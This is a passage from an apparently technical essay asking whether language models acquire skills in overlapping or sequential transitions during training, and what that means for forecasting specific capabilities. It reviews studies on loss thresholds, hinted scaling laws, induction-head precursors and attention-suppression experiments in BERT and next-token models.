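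*Physics of Skill Learning* tested a longer list of skills by repeating Michaud and colleagues' experiment with 500 parity puzzles, using several settings of Adam and several frequency distributions. When the kth most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−1.4), for example, loss should fall with training steps with an exponent of 0.4 if skills are learned strictly one after another, with equal time on each. The quanta theory predicts 0.29. With the Adam settings that trained best, the exponents tended to fall between the two predictions.

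The second explanation is that one skill needs another. A small network learned three parity puzzles that were equally common. The first two each used a separate pair of bits, and the third used all four of those bits. The network began to solve the third puzzle right after it mastered the first two. To check that this wasn't just because four-bit puzzles are harder, the researchers replaced the third puzzle with one that used four different bits, which the network learned much later. A similar control would strengthen the curriculum study by comparing a composite task with an equally hard one that can't use the same parts.

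### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for order by dividing a whole training run into stages. They trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters and tracked its degeneracy during training, meaning how freely its weights could change without changing the loss.

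Their measure is the local learning coefficient, λ. Around a minimum of the loss, the weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum form a region, and its volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks. With two weights and a loss shaped like a round bowl, the area shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ is 1. If one of the weights has no effect on the loss, the bowl becomes a trough and the area shrinks as the square root of ε, so λ is one half. λ is lower when the weights have more freedom to change without raising the loss. In practice, the researchers estimate λ by moving the weights randomly near a checkpoint and recording how much the loss rises.

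The motivation comes from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred solution is roughly the one that minimises

n·L + λ·ln n

for n examples and an average loss L. Suppose that a more complex solution lowers the loss by 0.01 nats but has a λ that is higher by 10. With few examples the simple solution wins, and at about 9,100 examples the preference flips. A model that followed this rule would switch suddenly from simple solutions to more complex ones. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, however, and Hoogland and colleagues treat the connection as an analogy.

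They placed a boundary wherever λ briefly stopped changing, which gave five stages. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage, and common longer phrases in the second. The two kinds of attention head in the induction circuit formed one after the other, in the third and fourth stages. Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages.

This supports a stable order for a few broad skills, two of which depend on each other. It is weaker evidence on whether the model learns one thing at a time, because dividing a training run at its pauses always produces consecutive stages, even if several changes happen within one stage. In the second stage, for example, the model both started using token positions and learned longer phrases. Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes to be more gradual in larger models.

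### A stable order with random timing

The order of two skills depends on how far apart their typical learning times are, compared with how much those times vary from run to run. Suppose that a run learns each skill within a factor of two of its typical time in about two-thirds of cases, and that the variations are independent. This table shows how often a run would learn two skills in the "wrong" order:

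| Ratio of the typical learning times | Runs that reverse the order |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 46% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 8 | 2% |

Models almost always learn skills in the same order when the skills differ greatly in difficulty, but the order often changes when they are similarly difficult. Both sets of results fit this pattern. Liu and colleagues' tasks range from copying a string to multi-step reasoning, so their order should be fairly stable. The 16 output bits in Baherwani and colleagues' puzzle were equally common and followed equally complex rules, so almost nothing except the random seed could determine which one the model learned first.

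Even at face value, a correlation of 0.81 is compatible with considerable randomness in timing. If typical learning times differ among tasks by about a factor of four either way, each task's time could still shift by about a factor of two between models. The shifts could be larger if the tasks that no model learned inflate the correlation. A model that learned every task twice as fast as another would also have exactly the same order.

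None of this shows whether a model learns skills concurrently, because it can learn them in parallel and still finish learning them one after another. To settle that, we would also need to know how long each transition lasts.

Baherwani and colleagues come closest to supplying that number. They describe a sharp rise between one checkpoint and the next, which takes at most 1,000 steps, or 0.7% of the run. If a model learned 1,000 skills that quickly, evenly spread over the run, it would be learning about seven at any moment. With 100 skills, it would usually be learning one or none. But they measured the rise in the probability of one token on selected prompts. The loss on that token could start to fall earlier, and the whole skill takes longer to learn if the rise comes at different steps for different prompts. The patching results also suggest that many of the parts are in place before the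 output changes, so a count based on the weights would probably be higher.

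## What concurrent learning implies for forecasts of particular capabilities

Forecasters can predict a language model's aggregate loss well. But if the model learns its skills through many separate transitions, the loss adds them all together, so it indicates how much a larger model will learn but not which skills it will gain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

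The argument has two premises, that aggregate loss is predictable and that it is a sum of many transitions. Both premises and the conclusion need qualifying.

### What a forecast of the loss contains

The loss is predictable only for a well-tuned training recipe. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. No law was visible when only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings were tried at each size. With 64 combinations, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. *Small-Scale Experiments* warns that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors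 even with good tuning.

The evidence for the second premise is weaker. Wang and colleagues could rebuild the slope of the loss curve from one fitted step per token, but their method would also fit a step to a token that the model learned gradually.

The conclusion doesn't depend on that premise, though, because an average hides its parts whether they change suddenly or slowly. A school's average mark can rise by two points every year, and that still isn't enough to predict which pupils will pass chemistry. If the loss on a skill falls gradually, the obvious remedy is to measure that skill separately and extrapolate its own curve. Sudden transitions would remove this remedy, because a loss that stays flat and then drops has no trend to extrapolate until the drop has begun.

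The conclusion is also too strong. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss usually have much the same capabilities, so the loss is evidence of what a model can do. But nobody knows which capabilities go with a given loss until someone has trained a model to that loss.

### A thousand skills in one doubling

Suppose today's best model lacks 1,000 skills, and each has a 10% chance of appearing when developers next double the computation. If the skills appear independently, the expected number is 100, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9. The total will almost certainly fall between 70 and 130. A forecaster can therefore predict the total closely but can give any particular skill only a 10% chance of appearing.

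Now suppose that the skills come in 20 blocks of 50, and that all the skills in a block need the same prerequisite and arrive as soon as the model has it. Each skill still has a 10% chance, so the expected number is still 100, but the total is much less certain:

| How the skills depend on one another | Expected number | Standard deviation | Chance that none arrive | Chance of 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
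| Independent | 100 | 9 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 100 blocks of 10 | 100 | 30 | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 20 blocks of 50 | 100 | 67 | 12% | 13% |
| One block of 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 90% | 10% |

The general formula for the variance is

N·p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of skills, p is the chance that each arrives, and ρ is the average correlation between two skills. With 20 blocks of 50, ρ is only about 0.05, because most pairs of skills belong to different blocks and have nothing to do with each other. So a dependence that would be hard to detect in a typical pair makes the standard deviation seven times as large.

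The difference would barely change the aggregate loss. If each skill lowers the loss by 0.00001 nats, 67 extra skills lower it by about 0.0007 nats. Doubling the parameters of a model with a loss of 3 nats lowers its loss by roughly 200 times as much. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with any row of the table, as long as the skills make up a small enough part of the loss.

In this calculation, the number of skills a model gains during a doubling depends on how many transitions finish, not on whether the model was learning 500 skills at once or one at a time. Large jumps in capability come mainly from dependence between skills. A model could learn hundreds of skills concurrently and still improve very evenly if those skills were largely independent.

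Dependence between skills can also make forecasting easier. If 1,000 skills fall into 20 blocks of 50, each with a shared prerequisite, a forecaster can watch 20 prerequisites instead of 1,000 skills. When one skill in a block appears, the forecaster should expect the other 49.

Some evidence suggests that real skills depend on one another. Liu and colleagues found that composite tasks usually emerged no earlier than their parts, though this could be partly because composite tasks are harder. But their study doesn't give a value of ρ for a broad set of real skills, and without one we can't tell which row of the table is closest to the truth.

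### How much warning a transition gives

For a given number of skills, transitions overlap more when each one takes longer, and a longer transition gives more warning. In the equations of Nam and colleagues, with a starting value of 0.001, a skill that is half learned at step 100,000 is 1% learned by about step 33,000 and 10% learned by about step 68,000. Anyone who could measure partial learning of that skill would have tens of thousands of steps' notice before it was half learned.

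A narrow transition gives much less warning. Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability of a correct token jumped from one checkpoint to the next, so tracking that probability alone would have given almost no warning.

What a forecaster can use therefore depends on how the model learns:

| How the model learns its skills | Aggregate loss | Warning that one skill is about to arrive |
|---|---|---|
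| Gradually | smooth | a trend in the loss on that skill |
| In wide, overlapping transitions | smooth | partial progress on that skill |
| In narrow transitions with a stable order | smooth | the arrival of the skills that usually precede it |
| In narrow transitions at random times | smooth | a precursor inside the model, if one exists |
| In transitions that all coincide | flat, then a cliff | no trend in the loss on the skill or in the total |

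Four of the five rows have the same smooth loss curve, so researchers have had to look at particular skills to find out which of them applies. Most attempts to forecast capabilities effectively assume that one of these rows is correct.

### Loss thresholds

The closest link between aggregate loss and particular capabilities comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks after about every 43 billion tokens of training. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell along the same curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if their losses were equal.

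Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

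Strict scoring doesn't easily explain the threshold, at least on the two exams. Du and colleagues rescored them using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. Steadily rising log-odds can make a probability look flat at first, but only if it starts near zero. With four options it starts at 25%, so a steady rise would show immediately. The average could still have stayed flat if gains on easy questions cancelled losses on hard ones. On the two mathematics sets, they counted only exact answers, so the p^L effect may account for part of the plateau.

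The four benchmarks' nearly equal thresholds are weaker evidence than they seem for a block like those in the thousand-skill example. One benchmark is a translation of another, and the other two are similar exams, so only two kinds of task began to improve at about the same loss. They might share a prerequisite, or the agreement might be chance.

A threshold works well for forecasting once someone has found it. A developer who knows that GSM8K scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2 nats can use the scaling law to calculate how large a model must be to reach that loss. But a developer whose models had all stayed above 2.2 nats would have seen four flat lines and had no way to tell from them whether scores would start to rise at 2.2 nats, at 1.9 or not at all. Du and colleagues also conclude that extrapolating from models with a higher loss cannot predict every ability.

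Thresholds also don't carry over between model families, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer divides it. Lourie and colleagues cite later work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that the correspondence between loss and capability stayed the same across different sizes, training settings, architectures and even tokenizers when the pretraining data was the same, but can fail when the data differs.

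This correspondence can hold even though runs of one model with similar losses can differ in their skills. The two findings probably differ mainly in scale. Baherwani and colleagues tested single prompts on models with at most 410 million parameters, whereas a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, so differences between runs largely cancel.

### How often benchmark trends hold

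A more direct method is to fit a curve to the benchmark scores of small models and extend it to larger ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often this should work by testing whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly after a flat stretch.

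The 61% of tasks that scaled irregularly fall into five kinds, and only one of these is breakthroughs, so the figure doesn't show that models learn 61% of tasks suddenly. The transition conjecture gives no particular reason to expect some of the other irregularities, such as scores that decline as models grow. Some of the irregular curves may also be due to chance, since Zhao and colleagues found that the same training recipe can produce a jump or a nearly straight line, depending on the random seeds.

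The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models trained on two different web collections followed the same curve when the loss was measured on ordinary web text. When it was measured on computer code, one collection appeared much better. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, switching from one text to the other changed which collection looked better.

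Even the type of trend could differ between laboratories. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and the researchers highlight three on which the two studies' models behaved differently. Scores on one commonsense test rose and fell as models grew in the first study but improved cleanly in the second, perhaps because the studies used different numbers of answer options. A yes-or-no reading test showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

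Lourie, Hu and Cho say that their result is about current practice and that better methods might overcome the problem. Their data also came from only two projects. Still, the 39% applies to tasks on which researchers already had scores from a range of models. Forecasting a skill that no existing model has is harder, because all the scores are close to zero.

### Looking for progress in models that still fail

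An early proposal for forecasting capabilities, from 2022, was to track the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it). On seven BIG-bench tasks where accuracy rose sharply at some model size, the log-likelihood had been rising smoothly all along. The same measure might therefore show whether a worrying behaviour, such as deception, was on its way before any model displayed it. A rising trend would suggest that the behaviour would eventually appear, but not when.

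Critics objected that smooth curves on seven tasks that had jumped weren't very informative unless the curves looked different on tasks that never jumped. A rise in the probability of right answers can also be uninformative, since a model may give more probability to wrong answers too as it becomes more fluent. On one task, both probabilities rose slowly together and separated only when training computation passed about 10²² operations. Wei wrote in his reply to critics that the loss on correct answers had improved in small models whose accuracy was still close to random, but that he and his colleagues hadn't been able to use this to predict when accuracy would rise sharply.

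Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to attach a number to the forecast. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples move the starting point further. They described a benchmark score by

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss. The score stays at a floor B while the loss is above E, then rises in a straight line with slope A. To describe how E moves when the model trains on D examples, they used

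E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

They fitted these formulas to models fine-tuned on different amounts of data, D. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which the ability appears without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested the formulas on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which had not yet acquired the abilities, and checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then discarded the later checkpoints one after another to measure how early the method worked. On MMLU and GSM8K, it could predict the starting point from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary computation, while on the other two benchmarks it needed models trained with about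 half.

That isn't much notice for a developer who plans to increase computation tenfold. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolations for tasks that smaller models could already partly do. They also made one real forecast, for a difficult programming benchmark called APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of its problems, and the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because doing so required a larger model trained on the same data.

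The APPS forecast also shows that a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the predicted model size. The predicted starting point was about 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, and this gap corresponded to 4.6 times as many parameters. At the same rate, an error of 0.1 nats, which the researchers counted as a success elsewhere, would change the predicted size by a factor of two or three.

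These results are from 2024 and from models far weaker than current ones. A more recent method, from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, achieves much longer forecasts by making the test easier instead of training the model. They give the model part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words masked. In a third version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each word that the weaker one writes. The hint level H measures the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original test. They then fit one formula to all models and all hint levels:

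accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of the computation used in training, σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), L and A are its lower and upper limits (so L is not the loss), and F is a floor for models that are effectively guessing. C and H appear in the same sum, so help and scale can substitute for each other. If β₂ were three times β₁, raising H from 0 to 1 would help as much as a thousandfold increase in computation. Once the parameters are fitted to results from the small models, setting H to zero gives a forecast for a larger model without help.

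Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi, a series of open models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Without hints, scores on GSM8K stayed at the noise floor until training reached 10²² operations. When models could see half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. The version with a stronger model, fitted only to Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across their combinations of model families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

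A thousandfold extrapolation from models that score close to zero is a large advance on the fourfold extrapolation of 2024. But the researchers made these forecasts after the large models existed, and they chose the formula after looking at how accuracy varied across whole model families, including the largest models. The method also requires worked solutions, so it can't reveal a capability that nobody thought to test.

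The formula could fail for some skills even when solutions exist, because a hint might supply the part that the model lacks. If a model can do every calculation in a problem but can't plan the solution, a hint that includes the plan will make it look much closer to success than it is. The good fits suggest that this matters little for mathematics and exam questions, which draw on many skills, but it might matter more for a skill that depends on one missing circuit.

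The most interesting result for the conjecture about transitions is that, over about three orders of magnitude of computation, models scored almost identically near zero without help but improved steadily with it. The models were therefore getting closer to solving these problems even while their ordinary scores barely changed. Either wide, overlapping transitions or gradual learning would produce this pattern. The result isn't decisive, because a benchmark averages over many problems, and a model might still suddenly acquire what it needs for each one.

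Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for the same kind of hidden progress without having the model solve problems. They give the model an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each token, using ten measures such as the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions. They then average each measure in eight ways, some of which weight rare tokens or places where the model is uncertain more heavily.

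In their main test, they predicted how 18 reasoning models from six families would rank on difficult benchmarks. A combination of these measures had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.54 for the best single measure and 0.36 for the loss on general web text. They chose the combination using scores on other benchmarks. During training, the measures followed smooth power laws. When they extrapolated accuracy over an 18-fold increase in computation, the error was about half that of existing methods.

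The low figure for general loss doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, because these 18 models differed in their training data and post-training. When Patel and colleagues used a single measure, they most often selected how frequently the model's first choice matched the expert's token, with rare tokens counting for more. That makes sense if the tokens that decide whether a solution works are too rare to affect the aggregate loss.

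The two 2026 methods begin to address Wei's complaint that no smooth substitute had predicted the scores people care about. Both succeed by measuring a specific task more finely rather than by extracting information from the aggregate loss.

### A precursor as an alarm

When a skill depends on a known prerequisite, researchers can try to forecast when the skill will appear within a single training run. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) did this for induction heads, which need another head that attends to the previous token. He trained a two-layer transformer 30 times on an artificial language, changing only the seed. The models learned to copy repeated sequences at steps ranging from 5,650 to 7,400. In each run, he recorded when the first-layer head had clearly begun to attend to the previous token.

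The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the copying ability, which was about 15% of the training needed to reach it. Runs whose alarms went off earlier also tended to acquire the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, by which time the transition had already started.

Howe then fixed the rule in advance, predicting that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new runs. The prediction was correct in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. When he halved the learning rate, however, the gap between alarm and ability became 2.27 times as long, so the fixed number of steps no longer worked. The alarm came at a more stable fraction of the time needed to acquire the ability, typically 84% across 80 runs.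 A rule based on this fraction was correct in all five runs of a further test.

False alarms are the main danger of this approach, because a prerequisite often serves several skills and its arrival doesn't guarantee any particular one. Howe trained models that could not learn to copy, because their data contained no repetition or they had only one layer, and the precursor raised no false alarms in them. He then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. With this language, the precursor formed in all 10 models that couldn't learn to copy, and raised a false alarm each time. The false alarms disappeared when he also required an early sign of copying at the same moment as the precursor.

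However, the runs differed little in timing, so a forecaster who predicted step 6,525 for every run would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. Howe worked alone and studied one ability in very small models, and Olsson and colleagues had already identified that ability's precursor. As he points out, most capabilities that worry people have no known precursor, and a company that trains one very large model has no similar runs on which to calibrate an alarm.

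It does show, in a small case, that a transition can be both sudden and predictable. The copying ability had a visible prerequisite, so its timing, which looked random across seeds, was largely determined before the ability appeared. In the thousand-skill example, the dependence that makes the total so erratic would also give forecasters something to watch.

### ARC-AGI-3 and a steady index

Recent benchmark records seem to show a sudden gain on one benchmark amid steady overall progress. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, the foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments.

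Meanwhile, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose at about its usual pace, which Epoch has put at 14 to 15 points a year. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. At the usual pace, the index would have gained only about 7 points in the six months in which the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from almost nothing to over 60%.

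We would expect this pattern if the conjecture were true, but the pattern can't settle whether it is. The three record scores come from finished models, made by two companies, that differ in size, pretraining data and training after pretraining. Developers now train models extensively on tasks with checkable answers and teach them to use tools. A new ability might come from any of these changes, while the conjecture is about what happens during pretraining. A steady index is also weak evidence about the total amount a model has learned, since the index depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes.

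The harness alone can change a model's score a lot. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, the ARC Prize Foundation also tested it with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, and it scored 99.9%. That 37-point difference involved no learning, and it is more than half as large as the gain since March.

Even the suddenness is doubtful. If we treat the scores as probabilities, their log-odds were about −5.3 in March, −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September, a rise of roughly one unit a month in both periods. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but a steady rise in log-odds would have produced the same leap in the scores.

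## Experiments that would tell concurrent from sequential learning

To find out whether a model learns skills concurrently or one after another, researchers have to follow training runs closely and preferably intervene in them. The table lists five ways to do this and what three accounts predict for two skills, A and B, when the model normally learns A first. On the first account, each skill has its own transition and the transitions overlap. On the second, B depends on A, or can't improve while the model is still learning A. On the third, every skill improves steadily at its own pace.

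| Test | Overlapping, independent transitions | Dependent sequence | Gradual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely spaced checkpoints | The loss on each skill stays flat, drops and flattens; the drops overlap | The same shapes, but B's drop starts only once A's is well advanced | No flat stretch before the fall; a gradual curve fits at least as well |
| Many seeds | Learning times vary separately | When A is late, B is late | Both vary only with the run's overall speed |
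| Suppress or delay A | B arrives on time | B arrives late or never if it needs A, and early if A was in its way | B's curve hardly changes |
| Remove or add data for A | Only A moves | B moves too, though its own data are the same | A improves more slowly or quickly; B hardly changes |
| Put later parts into an earlier checkpoint | A's parts restore A alone | A's parts also help B to start | Each part helps a little; none makes a sudden difference |

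No single test is enough to tell concurrent from sequential learning. Closely spaced checkpoints can show that two skills arrive suddenly and in order, but not whether the second depends on the first or just takes the model longer to learn. Varying the random seed, suppressing a skill or changing the training data can show that one skill depends on another, but not that either arrives suddenly, since skills that improve gradually can also depend on one another.

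### Watching a transition as it happens

Baherwani and colleagues saw a probability jump between two Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. To see the shape of that jump, they would have needed a checkpoint about every 100 steps. Many studies have far fewer checkpoints than that. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) tested six model sizes at eight checkpoints each. One effect appeared in only one of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, and the researchers made no claim about its timing because eight checkpoints were too few to determine it.

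Researchers can record the losses during training without saving the model each time. A Pythia run trains on about 200 million tokens every 100 steps. Scoring a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so recording the loss on 10 million test tokens every 100 steps would add less than 2% to the run's computation.

The experiments also need the controls for gradual learning that the token-level studies lacked. For tokens chosen in advance, researchers could fit a sigmoid and several gradual curves to half of the checkpoints and see which best predicts the other half. They could then test how often the same method finds transitions in artificial gradual curves with realistic noise. Suppose it finds a transition in 35% of real curves and 30% of artificial ones. If it never misses a real transition, only about 7% of the real curves contain one.

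### Whether two skills are late together

Training a model many times with different random seeds would make the time at which it learns each skill vary by chance. If skill B depends on skill A, runs that learn A late should also learn B late. But some runs may learn everything faster than others, which would make the timing of unrelated skills vary together. Researchers would therefore have to compare each skill's timing with the average for many skills in the same run.

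With ten seeds, the correlation between two skills' learning times must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 25 seeds, 0.40 is enough. But 50 skills form 1,225 pairs, and about 60 of those would pass the 5% threshold by chance.

Small models already allow this kind of study. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied attention heads that help with ambiguous words by following nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model through all 154 published checkpoints.

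Some learning times hardly vary across seeds, which is the harder problem. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length, and induction heads emerged at nearly the same time within each combination. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token began to change around step 1,000 in every seed of the smallest Pythia model. The nearest published checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so differences of a few hundred steps wouldn't show. When learning times don't vary on their own, researchers have to change them deliberately.

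The lack of a correlation across finished models can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues compared 25 fully trained copies of BERT and found no relationship between how closely attention followed grammar and how well the model judged whether sentences were grammatical. Yet when they interfered with that attention during training, the model's grammatical ability got worse. Perhaps all 25 copies had enough of this attention that the differences between them no longer mattered. Comparing when each copy learned the two might have shown a relationship, but only five of the runs had intermediate checkpoints, and those were too far apart to time the jump in attention.

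### Suppressing grammatical attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues' suppression experiment is the closest anyone has come to the third test in a realistic language model. They use the term "syntactic attention structure" for BERT's attention to grammatically related words. To measure it, they took the best attention head for each type of grammatical relation and checked how often the word it attended to most was the right grammatical partner.

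To control it, they added a term to the loss:

L = L_MLM + λ·Σγ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L_MLM is BERT's ordinary loss on hidden words. The sum covers pairs of grammatically related words, and γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head of any layer, counting both directions. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The researchers trained with three random seeds in each condition.

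In ordinary training, the grammar score began its rapid rise only after the attention pattern had levelled off, while the loss was still falling steeply. The table gives the ordinary loss and the grammar score, for which guessing earns 50%:

| Grammatical attention | Loss, step 100,000 | Grammar, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | Grammar, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
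| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Neither attention nor grammar clearly jumped under the constant penalty, which supports a sequence in which grammar depends on attention. The timing supports this too, because when the researchers moved the jump in attention earlier or later, the jump in grammar still came after it. In the model they rewarded, grammar began to improve before the attention pattern had levelled off, so one skill can depend on another and still be learned partly at the same time.

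Chen and colleagues go too far in calling the attention pattern necessary for grammatical ability. A score of 67% is well above chance, so the model learned a good deal of grammar without the pattern, and they acknowledge that it represented some of that grammar in other ways. The penalty also made the model worse in general. Penalising attention between random pairs of words would have shown how much of the loss in grammar came from this general decline, but they don't report such a control.

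Suppression also made the loss begin its first steep fall earlier than usual, at about step 6,000, as the model learned what the researchers call an alternative strategy. They think this strategy relied more on distant words and less on nearby grammar. So grammatical attention seems to have been holding back another useful way of predicting words, somewhat as one puzzle held back another in the domino effect.

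When the researchers lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, the attention pattern appeared sooner and was stronger, and at step 100,000 the model had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary one. By step 300,000 this advantage had disappeared. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump in attention, and long enough suppression prevented it. Lifting the penalty during the alternative strategy's own transition left a worse model than lifting it before or after.

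### The same skills, together or in turn

An appendix to the BERT study comes closest to distinguishing simultaneous from consecutive learning. It reports a test that hid one word in each of many short passages, which varied in length, and measured the probability that the model gave to the correct word. In the ordinary model, performance jumped at every passage length at the same time, around when grammatical attention appeared. In the model with that attention suppressed, the jumps came one after another, starting with the longest passages and moving to shorter ones.

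This suggests that the same improvements can arrive together in one model and one after another in a different model. But the ordinary model's jumps came later in training, when checkpoints were saved less often, and Chen and colleagues point out that jumps in quick succession would have looked simultaneous. A few dozen extra checkpoints around step 20,000 might have shown whether they were.

The suppressed model is also a small real example of what Nanda and Lieberum proposed. Its overall loss fell smoothly from the start of the alternative strategy, while performance on the short passages went through visible transitions. The example is weaker because performance was measured as probability, which can jump when log-odds rise steadily. The passage lengths also aren't separate skills, since a model that gets better at using nearby words will improve on both long and short passages.

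BERT is a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, while today's chatbots start from models that predict the next token from the preceding text alone. Both kinds of model use attention and learn by gradient descent, so experiments on BERT can show that abrupt, dependent transitions happen in a network trained on ordinary text, but not that a next-token model acquires grammar at a similar point or with a comparable drop in loss. A 12-layer model trained on Wikipedia and books also provides little evidence about skills such as writing software, which today's models are also trained on after pretraining.

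### Suppressing copying in a next-token model

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on a more modern kind of model. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that the induction-head transition might enable many other abilities. The new experiment tested whether a model that got little practice at copying could still learn to use examples in its prompt.

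Researchers trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens, saving checkpoints every 100 steps. One model trained normally. For the other, they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7% of the total. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time and the altered model 13.3%. A third model, for which they excluded the same number of tokens chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the altered model's low score came from losing practice at copying rather than from training on fewer tokens.

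They then gave the models 34 tasks whose answers weren't meant to be copied from the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. The two models began to learn these tasks at about the same time. By the end of training, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, the altered model did better, averaging 22.1% compared with 15.1%.

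This matches the table's prediction for independent skills. The abrupt change in how much the model gained from context also disappeared in the altered model. In the ordinary model, the change appeared only on tokens that copying could predict. Much of the bump therefore seems to come from the model learning to copy, rather than learning many abilities at once.

The experiment weakened copying but didn't eliminate it, and one attention head still gradually developed a strong tendency to match repeated sequences over 1,800 steps. A small part of the circuit might have been enough to support learning from context. The main comparison used one seed, although two further seeds and a larger model showed similar trends. Accuracy was also low throughout, so the experiment can't show whether harder kinds of learning from context depend on copying.

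### Changing the data, and the grouped loss

Researchers can also change the training data instead of the model, by removing the text that teaches one skill. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a way to do this that needs little compute, which is to return to a checkpoint, edit the relevant documents in the data that came next, retrain on the edited version and compare the results. To test whether B depends on the removed skill, the retraining would have to continue until the point where B normally appears. It would also need a control run that removes the same amount of unrelated text, like the random-token control in the copying experiment. Researchers could also test for dependence by giving the model extra practice, as Wang and colleagues did on tokens it was about to learn, if they also recorded when other skills appeared.

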